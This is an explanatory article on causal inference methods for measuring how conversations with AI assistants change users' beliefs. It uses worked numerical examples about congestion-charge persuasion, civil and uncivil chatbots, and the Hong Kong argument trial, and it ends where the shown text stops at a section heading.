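# Causal inference methods for measuring how AI assistants change users' beliefs

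## Why a conversation is a difficult treatment to study

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that separates the effects of an action from what would have happened anyway. Doctors use it to test drugs, and political scientists use it to find out whether a campaign message changes anyone's mind. Researchers now use it to measure whether talking to an AI assistant changes what a person believes, and by how much. Developers and regulators also want to know, since some of the change might come from manipulation.

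A simple experiment on persuasion uses a leaflet. Suppose a city is debating a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre. A researcher randomly gives half of her volunteers a leaflet supporting the charge and the other half one about gardening, then asks everyone what they think of the charge. Some people will only skim the leaflet, but she knows exactly what the treatment was because everyone in the treatment group received the same text.

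If a chatbot instructed to argue for the charge replaces the leaflet, the volunteers no longer all receive the same text. One asks what the charge will cost a nurse on night shifts and gets six messages about exemptions, another wants to talk about air quality, and a third types "ok" four times and leaves. Each has a different conversation and writes part of it. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) traces the difficulty of studying such a treatment to its responsiveness. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask why the reader disagrees or change its tone when the reader turns hostile, so participants help produce the treatment whose effect the researcher wants to measure.

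Researchers study conversations despite these difficulties because conversations persuade more than fixed texts do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message and let others talk to the model that wrote it. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. They moved opinion 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than the message with one model and 3.60 points (52%) more with another, which implies a shift of about 7 points from the message and 10 from the conversation.

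### Potential outcomes and random assignment

In a fictitious experiment, six volunteers each talk to one of two assistants. Z is 1 for volunteers assigned to the assistant that argues for the charge, and 0 for those assigned to the one that chats about gardening. The outcome Y is a volunteer's support for the charge afterwards, from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favour). Each volunteer has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), the rating she would give after the persuading assistant, and Y(0), the rating she would give after the gardening one.

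| Volunteer | Y(0), after the gardening assistant | Y(1), after the persuading assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Ben | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Chloe | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Dev | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| Eva | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Farid | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| Average | 50 | 55 | +5 |

No researcher sees the whole table, because Ana talks to only one of the assistants and the rating she would have given after talking to the other stays unknown. Hernán and Robins treat this as a missing data problem in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), which works through a larger table of this kind about heart transplants in the family of Zeus. Because of the missing ratings, researchers generally can't determine the effect on any one person, but they can still estimate the average effect.

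So the researcher aims to estimate the average in the bottom right-hand cell, which is 5 points. This average is her *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and she should state it before she chooses a method. An average can hide large differences between people. Farid, for example, moved against the charge. In Hernán and Robins's table the average effect is zero, although the transplant kills six of the twenty relatives and saves six others. An assistant that pushed half its users one way and half the other way, by equal amounts, would also have an average effect of zero.

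Suppose first that the volunteers choose for themselves instead of drawing lots. Dev, Eva and Farid, who already like the charge, pick the assistant that agrees with them, and the other three pick gardening. The researcher sees average ratings of 72 and 30, a gap of 42 points. The persuading assistant produced 2 of those points, its average effect on its three users. The two groups would have differed by the other 40 even if all six people had talked about gardening. This is *confounding*, in which something (here, prior opinion) influences both which treatment people get and how they answer afterwards.

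*Random assignment* makes treatment independent of the volunteers' opinions. There are twenty ways to pick three of the six volunteers for the persuading assistant. The gap between the groups is 10 points if Ana, Dev and Farid are picked and 0 if the other three are. These average 5, the true effect. The same is true of any draw and its reverse, in which the groups swap assistants, because the two draws together include each volunteer's rating under both assistants. The average over all twenty draws is therefore also 5. Statisticians call the difference between the group averages an *unbiased* estimate of the average effect, and *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments* (2024) traces its use to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1923.

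An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true effect. With six people, the twenty possible draws give estimates from −32 to 42, and the draw that gives 42 is the grouping the volunteers chose for themselves. The remedy is to recruit more people, because among thousands of volunteers, draws as lopsided as that one hardly ever occur.

The lottery measures the *assignment effect*, also called the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to different conditions, whatever conversation they then had. *Errors in the implementation, analysis, and reporting of randomization*, a guide for nutrition researchers, similarly explains that a trial tests the effect of assigning people to a diet rather than the effect of eating it, because some of them will not eat it. The volunteer who typed "ok" four times therefore stays in the analysis.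 Dropping her would reintroduce self-selection, since a distaste for politics plausibly affects both how long people talk and what they think of the charge.

The lottery also secures *overlap*, or positivity, the requirement that each treatment had a real chance of occurring in the situations studied. If the software sent every car owner to the gardening assistant, researchers could not learn from data about cyclists how the persuading assistant affects car owners. A coin toss between the two assistants prevents this, but it does not guarantee overlap for the replies within a conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine a participant who keeps voicing distrust of elections to a chatbot that always answers politely. If a rude reply never follows a history like that, researchers cannot learn from the data what a rude reply would have done.

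### The assistant as a response policy

For the purposes of a trial, an assistant is its *response policy*, the rule that turns the conversation so far into the assistant's next message. The model, its instructions and its settings together determine this rule, which is usually partly random. If H is the *conversation history*, everything both sides have said before a given message, and A is the message itself, then the response policy is the set of probabilities P(A | H) for each possible message after each possible history.

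The software draws each message, A, from the probabilities for the current history, H. The participant reads the message and replies. The software then adds both messages to H and draws its next message from the probabilities for the longer history. The final transcript is the *realised conversation*. Assignment, Z, determines which set of probabilities the software uses, but it does not determine the transcript, because the participant writes part of it.

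When a researcher assigns each user to one of two response policies, she is comparing two treatments, even though every user's transcript is different. This answers the objection that a chatbot has as many versions as users, so its effect is not well defined. The objection draws on Hernán and Robins's warning that "the effect of a heart transplant" has no clear meaning if surgeons differ in skill, since the same patient might live under one surgeon and die under another.

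Ana might have finished at 24 if the persuading assistant had opened with parking revenue, and at 36 if it had asked about her asthma. Her Y(1) is the probability-weighted mean of the ratings she could give under that policy, and the 30 in the table can stand for that mean. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) treats potential outcomes in this way: a person has a distribution of outcomes under each treatment, and the average effect is a difference between means. The randomness within each conversation adds noise to the trial but no bias. Ana's questions and evasions don't cause bias either, because they are part of how she responds to that assistant, and random assignment is as likely to put people like her in one group as in the other.

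The argument assumes that each participant's outcome depends only on her own assignment, which fails if participants discuss their conversations with each other. It also assumes that the assistant's policy stays the same throughout the trial. Fresh and Shin describe a system that learns from early participants which arguments work on sceptics, then uses those arguments on later participants. People who join such a trial late talk to a different assistant from those who joined early, so the average effect doesn't describe either version.

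Even when all this holds, the 5 points measure the effect of the policy as a whole. They do not show whether a longer or more factual conversation would have done more. Comparing transcripts by length or content does not show this either, because participants helped determine both. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) illustrates the problem with a crisis counselling service that works by text message. Counsellors who use more positive language may get better results because congenial clients draw out such language and are also easier to satisfy. When Zhang and her co-authors corrected for such problems, they found that naive comparisons often overstate the causal link.

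*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives an example of confounding in chatbot data. If people with homework questions get more facts in their answers and also use the product more, then facts will appear to increase use, even for people who came to talk about a relationship. Researchers need further randomisation or stronger assumptions to isolate the effect of one message, or of one *feature* (a measurable property of a message or conversation, such as its civility or its number of factual claims). They also need them to estimate what would happen if some kind of message became more likely, or to identify which component of a dialogue produces its effect.

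This limitation matters more for testing a theory about civility than for deciding whether to release an assistant. The study measures the combined effect of civility and other features, and the assistant's users will encounter that same combination.

### How researchers measure belief

Researchers mostly measure beliefs by asking participants to report them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, participants marked their belief on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. They then either talked to a model for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with information on them, and afterwards gave their final position. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise asked participants how much they agreed with a set of political statements before and after the conversation. On a 0-to-100 scale, a point is the same as a percentage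 point.

Asking volunteers for a rating before the conversation as well as after it makes the estimate more precise. Suppose all six volunteers began at the ratings in the gardening column, and that an hour of talking about gardening changes nobody's rating. If the researcher compares changes in rating instead of final ratings, the large initial difference between Ana and Farid no longer affects the estimate. The twenty possible draws then give estimates between 1.3 and 8.7 points, instead of between −32 and 42. She still needs the gardening group because opinions can change between the two ratings for reasons unrelated to an assistant.

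*Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) tested whether asking a question before the treatment biases the answers people give afterward, for instance because they repeat themselves to seem consistent. It found that asking both times substantially increased precision, with little or no bias. This evidence comes from survey experiments, so it supports the practice in chatbot trials only by analogy.

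Because scales differ between studies, researchers often convert effects from points into *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary between people. They divide the effect in points by the SD in points. The ratings in the gardening column have an SD of about 22 points, so an effect of 5 points is about 0.23 SD. Among people who mostly agree with one another, with an SD of 10, the same effect would be 0.5 SD. A larger effect in SD therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone moved further along the scale. Comparisons in SD are safer within one study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report 0.36 SD for a single openly persuasive conversation and 0.034 SD for eight weeks of covert argument, about a tenth as much.

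### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use *persuasion* to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts and sound reasons, which the listener can examine and reject. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for instance by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. Philosophers have not agreed on how to separate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews theories that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes cases that don't fit them well. A teenager's nagging for a new phone, for example, can seem manipulative even though it hides nothing and tricks nobody.

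A rating scale cannot distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, wherever the line between them is drawn. Ana's rating may rise from 20 to 30 because the assistant gave her accurate traffic counts or because it made some up, and Y is the same in both cases. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of belief change persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy because a conversation may contain both kinds of influence. Harmful outcomes do not distinguish the two either. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed and colleagues accept that rational persuasion can also lead to harmful outcomes, but they attribute only to manipulation the harm that the process itself does to a person's autonomy or the integrity of her thinking. A manipulative message that convinces nobody leaves Y unchanged, so a researcher who wants to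 detect manipulation has to examine the assistant's messages as well as the ratings.

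## A civil and an uncivil chatbot: which effects random assignment reveals

Fresh and Shin develop their framework through a hypothetical experiment on whether civil political conversation strengthens trust in democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns each volunteer to one of two chatbots, one instructed to be respectful and the other to be confrontational. After the conversation, she asks them how much they trust democratic institutions, for example on a scale from 0 to 100.

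Two of the volunteers draw the uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist answers its first jab calmly and soon has it talking politely, because language models reproduce patterns from their training data, including how people respond to someone who defuses a quarrel. A 22-year-old internet troll insults it straight away, and the exchange gets nastier from there. Anyone who read the two transcripts without knowing about the lottery would call the therapist's conversation civil and the troll's uncivil, although both of them met the same chatbot. A researcher who wants "the effect of an uncivil conversation" therefore has to decide which effect she means. Fresh and Shin distinguish these:

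| Effect of | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | How does trust differ if people draw one condition instead of the other? |
| Opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | How much does the chatbot's first message matter? |
| Response policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What happens if a developer deploys one assistant instead of another? |
| Message given history | E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)] | What if the chatbot had sent a different message at this point? |
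| Whole conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | What if people had this conversation instead of that one? |
| Feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | What does incivility itself do? |
| Dose | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | What do ten uncivil messages do that two would not? |

Y is the trust a volunteer would report if the item in brackets took that value, and E is the average over volunteers. A design *identifies* an effect if it would reveal the effect exactly with unlimited volunteers.

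### Assignment, opening message and response policy

Estimating the assignment effect requires four assumptions. Overlap and the absence of influence between volunteers are familiar from the congestion-charge example. *Consistency* requires each condition to be well defined, so that a volunteer's observed outcome is her potential outcome under the condition she was assigned. *Ignorability* requires assignment to be independent of the potential outcomes. The lottery secures ignorability and overlap, but the researcher has to ensure consistency and prevent volunteers from influencing one another. Because the effect is that of assignment, the therapist stays in the uncivil group however pleasant her conversation was.

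The uncivil condition may include a rude scripted opening, instructions to stay rude, or both, and the effect of assignment is the effect of everything the condition includes. To isolate the effect of the opening message, the researcher randomises the opening and gives both groups the same response policy afterwards. The same four assumptions then apply to the message. The estimated effect includes whatever the opening leads to, such as a troll's retort and the chatbot's answer to it. This design doesn't work if the volunteer speaks first, because the chatbot's first message is then a reply to something the volunteer chose to write.

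To study the response policy, the researcher randomises the chatbot's instructions. She must also assume that each policy stays the same throughout the trial. She could study the opening and the policy in one trial by randomising them separately. A quarter of the volunteers would then get a rude opening from a chatbot with civil instructions.

### A harmless chatbot that seems to lower trust

Estimating the effect of a whole conversation requires the much stronger assumption that transcripts are assigned to people as if at random, which is plainly false for the therapist and the troll.

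Suppose 200 volunteers take part, 100 of them calm and 100 combative. Calm people start at 60 on trust and combative people at 40. Neither chatbot has any effect, so everyone finishes where they started. Random assignment gives each chatbot to 50 calm and 50 combative people. Average trust is 50 in both groups, and the researcher correctly finds an assignment effect of zero.

She then sorts the transcripts by whether the conversation turned out civil or uncivil. If calm people always end up in civil conversations and combative people in uncivil ones, average trust is 60 after a civil conversation and 40 after an uncivil one, so uncivil conversation appears to lower trust by 20 points. The same gap appears if she looks only at volunteers who drew the uncivil chatbot, because that group also contains 50 calm people at 60 and 50 combative people at 40. It also remains if she keeps only the conversations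 that went as instructed, because that leaves calm people with the civil chatbot and combative people with the uncivil one.

A weaker link between temperament and tone reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If 20% of calm people and 80% of combative people have an uncivil conversation, average trust is 56 after the civil conversations and 44 after the uncivil ones, a gap of 12 points.

Measuring trust beforehand would prevent the error in this example, since nobody's rating changes. But suppose that any political conversation, with either chatbot, lowers combative people's trust by 5 points. Both groups then fall by 2.5 points on average, so the assignment effect is still zero. If temperament again decides the tone of every conversation, sorting the transcripts by tone gives a fall of 5 points after uncivil conversations and none after civil ones. Measuring trust beforehand corrects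 for differences in people's initial trust, but not for differences in how their trust would have changed regardless of tone.

The same problem affects the dose, which is how much of a feature builds up over a conversation, such as the number of uncivil messages. Many theories of influence concern accumulation, since ten insults may have a large effect even if one has little, but participants usually help to set the dose. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a randomised trial of how language models shift views on policy, let participants send between two and ten messages. Random assignment supports its comparisons between models, but a comparison between people who sent ten messages and people who sent two would partly reflect differences in how interested they were.

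Random assignment can still serve as an instrument, a source of random variation in how much incivility people encounter, but only if the assigned chatbot affects trust through incivility alone.

### Why one feature is hard to isolate

If the researcher could remove the volunteers' influence and randomly assign whether each message is civil, she would learn the effect of sending those particular messages. She still wouldn't know the effect of civility, because an uncivil message usually differs from a civil one in other ways too. It may be shorter or angrier, or seem to come from someone less expert. Fresh and Shin call this *feature bundling*.

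Let D be the feature the researcher measures and B everything else in the message that affects the outcome. The researcher wants to estimate E[Y(d, B) − Y(d′, B)], the average effect of changing only the measured feature. Suppose incivility has no effect on trust, but each fact in a message raises trust by 2 points. If civil messages contain four facts on average and uncivil ones contain one, volunteers who get uncivil messages finish 6 points lower on average. Because the messages were randomly assigned, this difference is a real effect of the messages, but it comes from the missing facts.

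Asking a language model to rewrite a message "with only the tone changed" may change other things about the message too. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which uses a model to write candidate biographies with and without a military background, points out that models learn which words go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept can change others that usually accompany it. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues steered a model's output through its internal features, which gives tighter control than a written instruction. They still found that naive estimates were significantly biased and propose a statistical correction.

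The researcher can identify the feature's effect if the feature captures everything in the message that matters for trust, or if it varies independently of the rest. Fresh and Shin consider both conditions demanding. The difficulty depends partly on how researchers define the feature. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, argue that a treatment should include whatever necessarily changes along with it. Changing a passage's ideological orientation necessarily changes its rhetoric and content, so those belong to the treatment. By the same reasoning, warmth probably belongs to civility, but the number of facts does not, since researchers can and should include the same four facts in the civil and uncivil messages.

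### Whether the history removes the confounding

The effect of a message given the history compares two continuations of the same conversation. For example, a volunteer has just called elections a fraud, and the chatbot could reply courteously or insult her. Y(H, a) is the trust she would report if the chatbot sent message a after history H and the conversation then continued to its natural end.

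Identifying this effect requires overlap, meaning that both replies must have a positive probability after that history. It also requires consistency. Fresh and Shin doubt that consistency holds, because a line such as "I understand your concern" sounds sincere after a respectful exchange and patronising after a string of dismissals. Holding the whole history fixed addresses most of this concern, since the comparison then never mixes the two settings. Two people may still read the line differently after identical histories, but every average effect includes such differences.

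The remaining assumption is *sequential ignorability*. Among conversations with the same history (H), the chatbot's next message (A) must be unrelated to the trust people would report after either message. Fresh and Shin think this assumption usually fails because hidden traits of the volunteer (U), such as hostility or curiosity, still influence the message after the researcher has accounted for the history, so P(A | H, U) differs from P(A | H).

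This conflicts with the paper's definition of a response policy, under which the software chooses each message with probabilities that depend only on the history. The troll's hostility affects the chatbot only through the words he types, which are part of the history. If the history contains everything the software uses, then P(A | H, U) equals P(A | H), and sequential ignorability holds.

Another fictitious example shows both the bias and how to remove it. All 200 volunteers now talk to the same chatbot, and again nothing it says affects trust. In their first message, 80 of the combative people and 20 of the calm people insult it. The chatbot replies rudely to 90% of those who insulted it and to 10% of the others.

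| First message | Chatbot's reply | Calm people | Combative people | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Rude | 18 | 72 | 44 |
| Insult | Polite | 2 | 8 | 44 |
| No insult | Rude | 8 | 2 | 56 |
| No insult | Polite | 72 | 18 | 56 |

If the researcher ignores the history, average trust is 45.2 among the 100 people who got a rude reply and 54.8 among the 100 who got a polite one, so rudeness appears to lower trust by 9.6 points. Fresh and Shin are right about this comparison, because rude replies mostly follow insults and insults mostly come from combative people. Among people who began in the same way, however, those who got a rude reply have the same average trust as those who got a polite one. The apparent effect disappears without the researcher having to measure anyone's temperament.

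Nakamura and Imai make the corresponding point about texts. If researchers assign whole texts at random and record every word, each sentence is independent of the reader's potential outcomes, given the sentences before it. The parallel with chatbots is incomplete, though, because these readers write nothing. Micro-randomised trials, in which software randomises a treatment many times for each participant, are a closer parallel. For example, a phone app might randomise several times a day whether to send a prompt to go for a walk. The history then includes the participant's behaviour between prompts, which depends on hidden traits such as motivation. Qian (2025) nevertheless states in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* that the design guarantees sequential ignorability, because the app randomises each prompt with probabilities that depend only on the recorded history.

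Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, support both sides. They assume that a model's output is independent of the user's hidden state, given which model produced it and all the input that model received. They call this assumption natural for a system without memory, but they restrict it to a single round and say it generally fails in longer interactions. It fails if the recorded input stops at the user's first message, because later output depends on replies that the record leaves out. If the record includes each new message, the single-round argument applies at every turn.

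Fresh and Shin's claim is therefore too strong for an assistant whose only input is the logged text, but it holds in several situations that researchers often face.

The log may leave out something the assistant used. An assistant that remembers a user's temper from last week can respond to it today, even if today's transcript shows no sign of it. The assistant's instructions are also input, which matters in the model experiment because the two chatbots have different instructions. Suppose 40 volunteers with each chatbot reach the same tense but polite history. A conversation with the uncivil chatbot usually stays polite only if the volunteer is calm, so 30 of its 40 volunteers are calm. A conversation with the civil chatbot usually becomes tense only if the volunteer is combative, so 30 of its 40 are combative. The uncivil chatbot then sends a rude message 80% of the time and the civil one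 20% of the time. If the researcher pools the two groups, trust averages 53 after a rude message and 47 after a polite one, so rudeness appears to raise trust by 6 points. Within each chatbot's group the difference is zero, so the researcher has to match on the instructions as well as the transcript.

The researcher may also have to summarise the histories, since almost no two conversations are identical. If her summary records only that the volunteer talked about elections, it merges the rows of the table above, and her estimate will again include the false effect of 9.6 points. Fresh and Shin show in general that a summary must keep every aspect of the history that influences both the next message and the outcome.

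If the researcher knows the probabilities, she can weight each person by one over the probability of the message that person received, instead of summarising. Qian proves that this works in micro-randomised trials. In the table, a person who insulted the chatbot and got a rude reply counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 people, and a person who got a rude reply without insulting it counts as 1/0.1, or 10 people. The weighted average is 50 for both rude and polite replies. For an ordinary chatbot, the researcher would have to estimate the probabilities. She could do this by rerunning the chatbot many times on a logged history and counting how often it replies rudely, much as Jin and Syrgkanis rerun models on stored inputs to see what each would have written.

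Weighting cannot make up for a lack of overlap. If a chatbot answers courteous users rudely once in a thousand times, each user who gets a rude answer has to represent a thousand courteous users. If it never answers them rudely, the researcher has nobody to weight. Nakamura and Imai consider lack of overlap the main obstacle for texts, because earlier sentences can almost determine what comes next. They therefore study modest changes in how likely a sentence is, instead of forcing it to appear or disappear.

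Finally, nobody randomises what the volunteers write, so the argument covers the assistant's next message but not the volunteers' replies, the complete transcript or any dose that depends on how long a volunteer stays. Researchers also should not adjust for what happens after the message. If a rude reply makes people quit early, quitting is part of its effect, and comparing only the people who stayed would bring back self-selection.

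### Randomising the next message

Fresh and Shin propose moving the random assignment inside the conversation. Before the trial, the researcher decides which moments qualify, for example the chatbot's third message if the volunteer has expressed a view on elections by then. When a conversation reaches such a moment, the software saves the history and prepares a civil and an uncivil reply containing the same facts. It picks one at random, with a probability the researcher has set, and sends it. The chatbot then continues under its usual policy, and the volunteer rates her trust at the end.

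The probabilities may vary with the history, but *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) notes that the design guarantees overlap only if they all stay away from 0 and 1. The researcher can include more than two kinds of reply, since *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) gives the same guarantee for any number of options. Fresh and Shin warn that, even in this design, it is a strong assumption that the history removes all confounding. That caution seems misplaced, because the volunteers' traits cannot influence a random draw, and Fresh and Shin also show that the draw makes the message independent of the potential outcomes at the moments that qualify.

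Researchers already run trials that randomise the same person repeatedly, though over days instead of turns. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a 30-day study, randomly assigned each participant every day to one of five message-selection systems, some of which used language models. Qian analysed HeartSteps, a trial of activity suggestions sent by phone, and found that suggestions early in the study did more for long-term habits than later ones. A trial within conversations could test whether an early insult also matters more than a late one.

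The trial measures the effect of a message only at qualifying moments and only among volunteers who reach one. The effect also depends on how the chatbot behaves in the rest of the conversation. If a second insult adds little to the first, an insult will appear to have less effect in a trial where the chatbot is often rude. Qian points out that when phone prompts sent in quick succession become less effective, the true effect of a prompt differs between trials that send them with different probabilities.

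A message can also change who reaches the next random draw. Suppose a rude third message directly lowers trust by 3 points. A rude sixth message lowers it by 2, and the chatbot sends one to half of the volunteers who are still there. If the rude third message makes an extra 40% of volunteers leave before the sixth, each of them avoids an expected loss of 1 point. The total effect of the third message is then −2.6 points instead of −3. That is the correct estimate of what the message does in this conversation, but it does not describe the effect of rudeness in general.

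Changing tone mid-conversation also makes the chatbot less realistic. If it is courteous for two messages and insults the volunteer in the third, some people will think it is broken, and they may be reacting to the inconsistency. The researcher can make the switch less abrupt by contrasting warm replies with cool ones, but she then measures the effect of a milder treatment. Tone also remains bundled with a message's other features, because the software draws whole messages.

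### Grouping histories and restricting replies

Even if the researcher randomly assigns the third message to be civil or uncivil, she cannot estimate a separate effect for every conversation history, because each history occurs about once. She can instead group the histories, for example by whether the conversation has been civil, mixed or hostile so far, and estimate the effect of an uncivil message within each group. Fresh and Shin also define an average of these effects, weighted by how common each group is.

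The weights can change the average effect a great deal. Suppose an uncivil message lowers trust by 6 points in civil conversations, 2 in mixed ones and 0 in hostile ones. If 50% of conversations are civil, 30% mixed and 20% hostile, the average effect is −3.6 points. On a platform where 10% are civil, 30% mixed and 60% hostile, it is −1.2 points, even though the effect within each kind of conversation is the same. If a researcher reports only the average, her result partly reflects who volunteered for the study.

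Grouping conversations by their history loses detail, since a "civil" group may combine friendly chats with frosty ones. It can also cause bias, depending on how the message was chosen. If it was chosen at random, with the same probability throughout the group, the result is an unbiased estimate of the average effect across the group's histories. If the chatbot chose it, the chatbot may have reacted to frostiness that the grouping ignores, which would confound the estimate. Narrower groups reduce the problem but each contain fewer conversations.

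The most drastic remedy is to restrict what each side can say. The chatbot picks each reply from a short list, and the volunteer may have to do the same. If both have three options per message, the four messages before the chatbot's third can form only 81 different histories. A trial with 2,000 volunteers would have about 25 people per history on average. That is enough for direct comparisons once the researcher pools the results, although some histories would be rare. If only the chatbot has a list, the volunteers' free text still makes nearly every history unique.

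Fresh and Shin worry that such an exchange may no longer count as a conversation. The therapist could not calm the chatbot in her own way, and the troll could not invent an insult. The design is suitable for studying products that already offer suggested replies and for testing a specific theory about tone. It is a poor guide to open-ended assistants, whose users can raise any subject and get an answer.

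## Arguments about Hong Kong: changing how likely a message is

Restricting a chatbot to a few set replies ensures overlap, but the result barely resembles an ordinary conversation. Researchers who want to keep free text can instead ask what would happen if some feature of the messages became somewhat more or less common, rather than what would happen if every message had it. Statisticians call this kind of hypothetical change to the probability of a treatment a *stochastic intervention*. Nakamura and Imai use one to reanalyse a trial in which survey respondents read arguments about the 2019 Hong Kong protests.

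### The trouble with fixing a feature in every message

Suppose an assistant makes a factual claim in 20% of its messages, at random, and sends ten messages per conversation. A researcher wants to compare conversations in which every message contains a claim with conversations in which none does. About 11% of conversations contain no claim, but only one in ten million contains a claim in all ten messages, so she will probably have no data on the treatment she wants to study.

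Raising the share to 50% would help only somewhat, because ten messages that each either contain a claim or don't can form 1,024 sequences. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, calculates that a trial which randomises a yes-or-no treatment ten times needs nearly 12,000 patients, or about a dozen per sequence on average, to bring the chance of missing any sequence below 1%.

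Outside simple examples, the probabilities also change over time. *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (Kim, Kennedy and Naimi, 2019) reanalysed an 89-week trial of daily low-dose aspirin and pregnancy. By the end, more than half of the women were not following the protocol, and very few still took the tablets late in the study. The effect of taking aspirin in every week could not be estimated, even though the trial had randomly assigned 1,228 women to aspirin or a placebo.

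Comparing two response policies avoids this problem because each policy is already a distribution of messages. If one assistant makes a claim in 20% of its messages and another in 33%, random assignment reveals the difference in outcomes even if no conversation has a claim in every message. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (Schmidt and Wikle, 2026) gives a similar example, in which new guidelines for doctors change how many patients get a treatment but do not dictate each prescription.

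With a stochastic intervention, the second policy can be hypothetical. The researcher uses conversations with the 20% assistant to estimate what would have happened under a 33% assistant. This requires what Schmidt and Wikle call *weak positivity*, meaning that the hypothetical policy may only do things that the real one sometimes does.

### Multiplying the odds

Kennedy's intervention multiplies the odds of treatment by a number, δ, that the researcher chooses. If a message has the feature with probability p, the new probability is

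q = δp / (δp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and δ = 2, the odds double from 1:4 to 2:4, so q = 0.4/1.2, or one third. To estimate the outcome under the new probabilities, the researcher reweights the existing conversations. Each turn gets a weight equal to the new probability of what happened divided by the old one. A turn with the feature gets (1/3)/(1/5), or 1.67, and a turn without it gets (2/3)/(4/5), or 0.83. These weights are correct if p is the true probability of the feature at that turn, given everything that affects both the feature and the outcome.

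| Old probability, p | New probability, q, if δ = 2 | Weight with the feature | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 33% | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.05 | 0.53 |

A probability of 0 stays at 0 and a probability of 1 stays at 1, so the shift never requires a message that the assistant would not send. Kennedy proves that the effect can therefore be estimated without the usual overlap requirement. In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) consider such shifts especially useful when a treatment recurs, because overlap is then more likely to fail. The weights also stay moderate. With δ = 2, no turn gets a weight above 2, whereas estimating what would happen if the feature were always present gives a weight of 100 to a turn where the feature appeared despite having only a 1% chance.

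Suppose 100 people each read one message. The 20 who read a factual claim report average support of 62 for some policy, and the other 80 report 56. The claim appeared at random, so its effect is 6 points. Reweighting the sample to double the odds of a claim raises average support from 57.2 to 58.0, or 0.8 points. The first effect is the difference between reading a claim and not reading one, while the second is the change in average support when claims become more common. The second also depends on how likely a claim was to begin with. Doubling the odds from a starting probability of 50% would have raised support by 1 point. Comparing two assistants by the effect of "doubling the odds" therefore requires knowing how often each already used the feature. Kennedy describes such effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how outcomes would vary as a treatment became more common,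 but usually not which treatment a given person should get.

The method becomes fragile in long conversations, because a conversation's weight is the product of its turns' weights. If all ten turns of a conversation have the feature, each with a weight of about 1.67, the conversation's weight is about 165. If none do, it is about 0.16. The first conversation counts 1,024 times as much as the second, so an estimate can depend on a few unusual people.

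A common rule of thumb for estimating how much precision is lost to weighting is to divide the number of conversations by the average squared weight. With p = 0.2 and δ = 2, 1,000 one-turn conversations give about as much precision as 900 unweighted ones. That number falls to about 350 with ten turns per conversation and about 5 with fifty. A smaller shift loses much less precision. With δ = 1.2, which raises the probability from 20% to 23%, 1,000 fifty-turn conversations are still equivalent to about 745 unweighted ones.

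Fixing the feature in every turn would be far worse, because a conversation with a claim in each of its ten turns would get a weight of almost 10 million and every other conversation a weight of zero. Kim and colleagues prove that the odds shift's advantage in precision grows almost exponentially with the number of time points. But the odds shift only slows the growth of the weights, so a researcher with long transcripts still has to choose a small δ or shift the probability at only a few turns.

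### Half a million texts and 4,055 readers

The Hong Kong trial comes from *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023). A *latent treatment* is a feature of a text, such as an argument. To avoid tying an argument to one wording, Fong and Grimmer wrote many versions of each argument and combined two or three arguments at random, which made over 500,000 texts possible.

The surveys covered 1,983 people in December 2019 and 2,072 in October 2020. Each person read one text and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the United States should support the protesters. One text described protesters carrying American flags and police brutality. Another began with a law, passed under President George H. W. Bush, that committed the United States to preserving Hong Kong's freedoms, and then described the Tiananmen Square massacre. Nobody read most of the possible texts,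 so comparing whole texts was not feasible.

Nakamura and Imai take the American commitment as their treatment feature and ask whether its position in the text matters. Simply comparing people who read it first with people who read it second would suffer from feature bundling, so they try to hold the other features of the sentences fixed without having to list them.

### From sentences to an estimate

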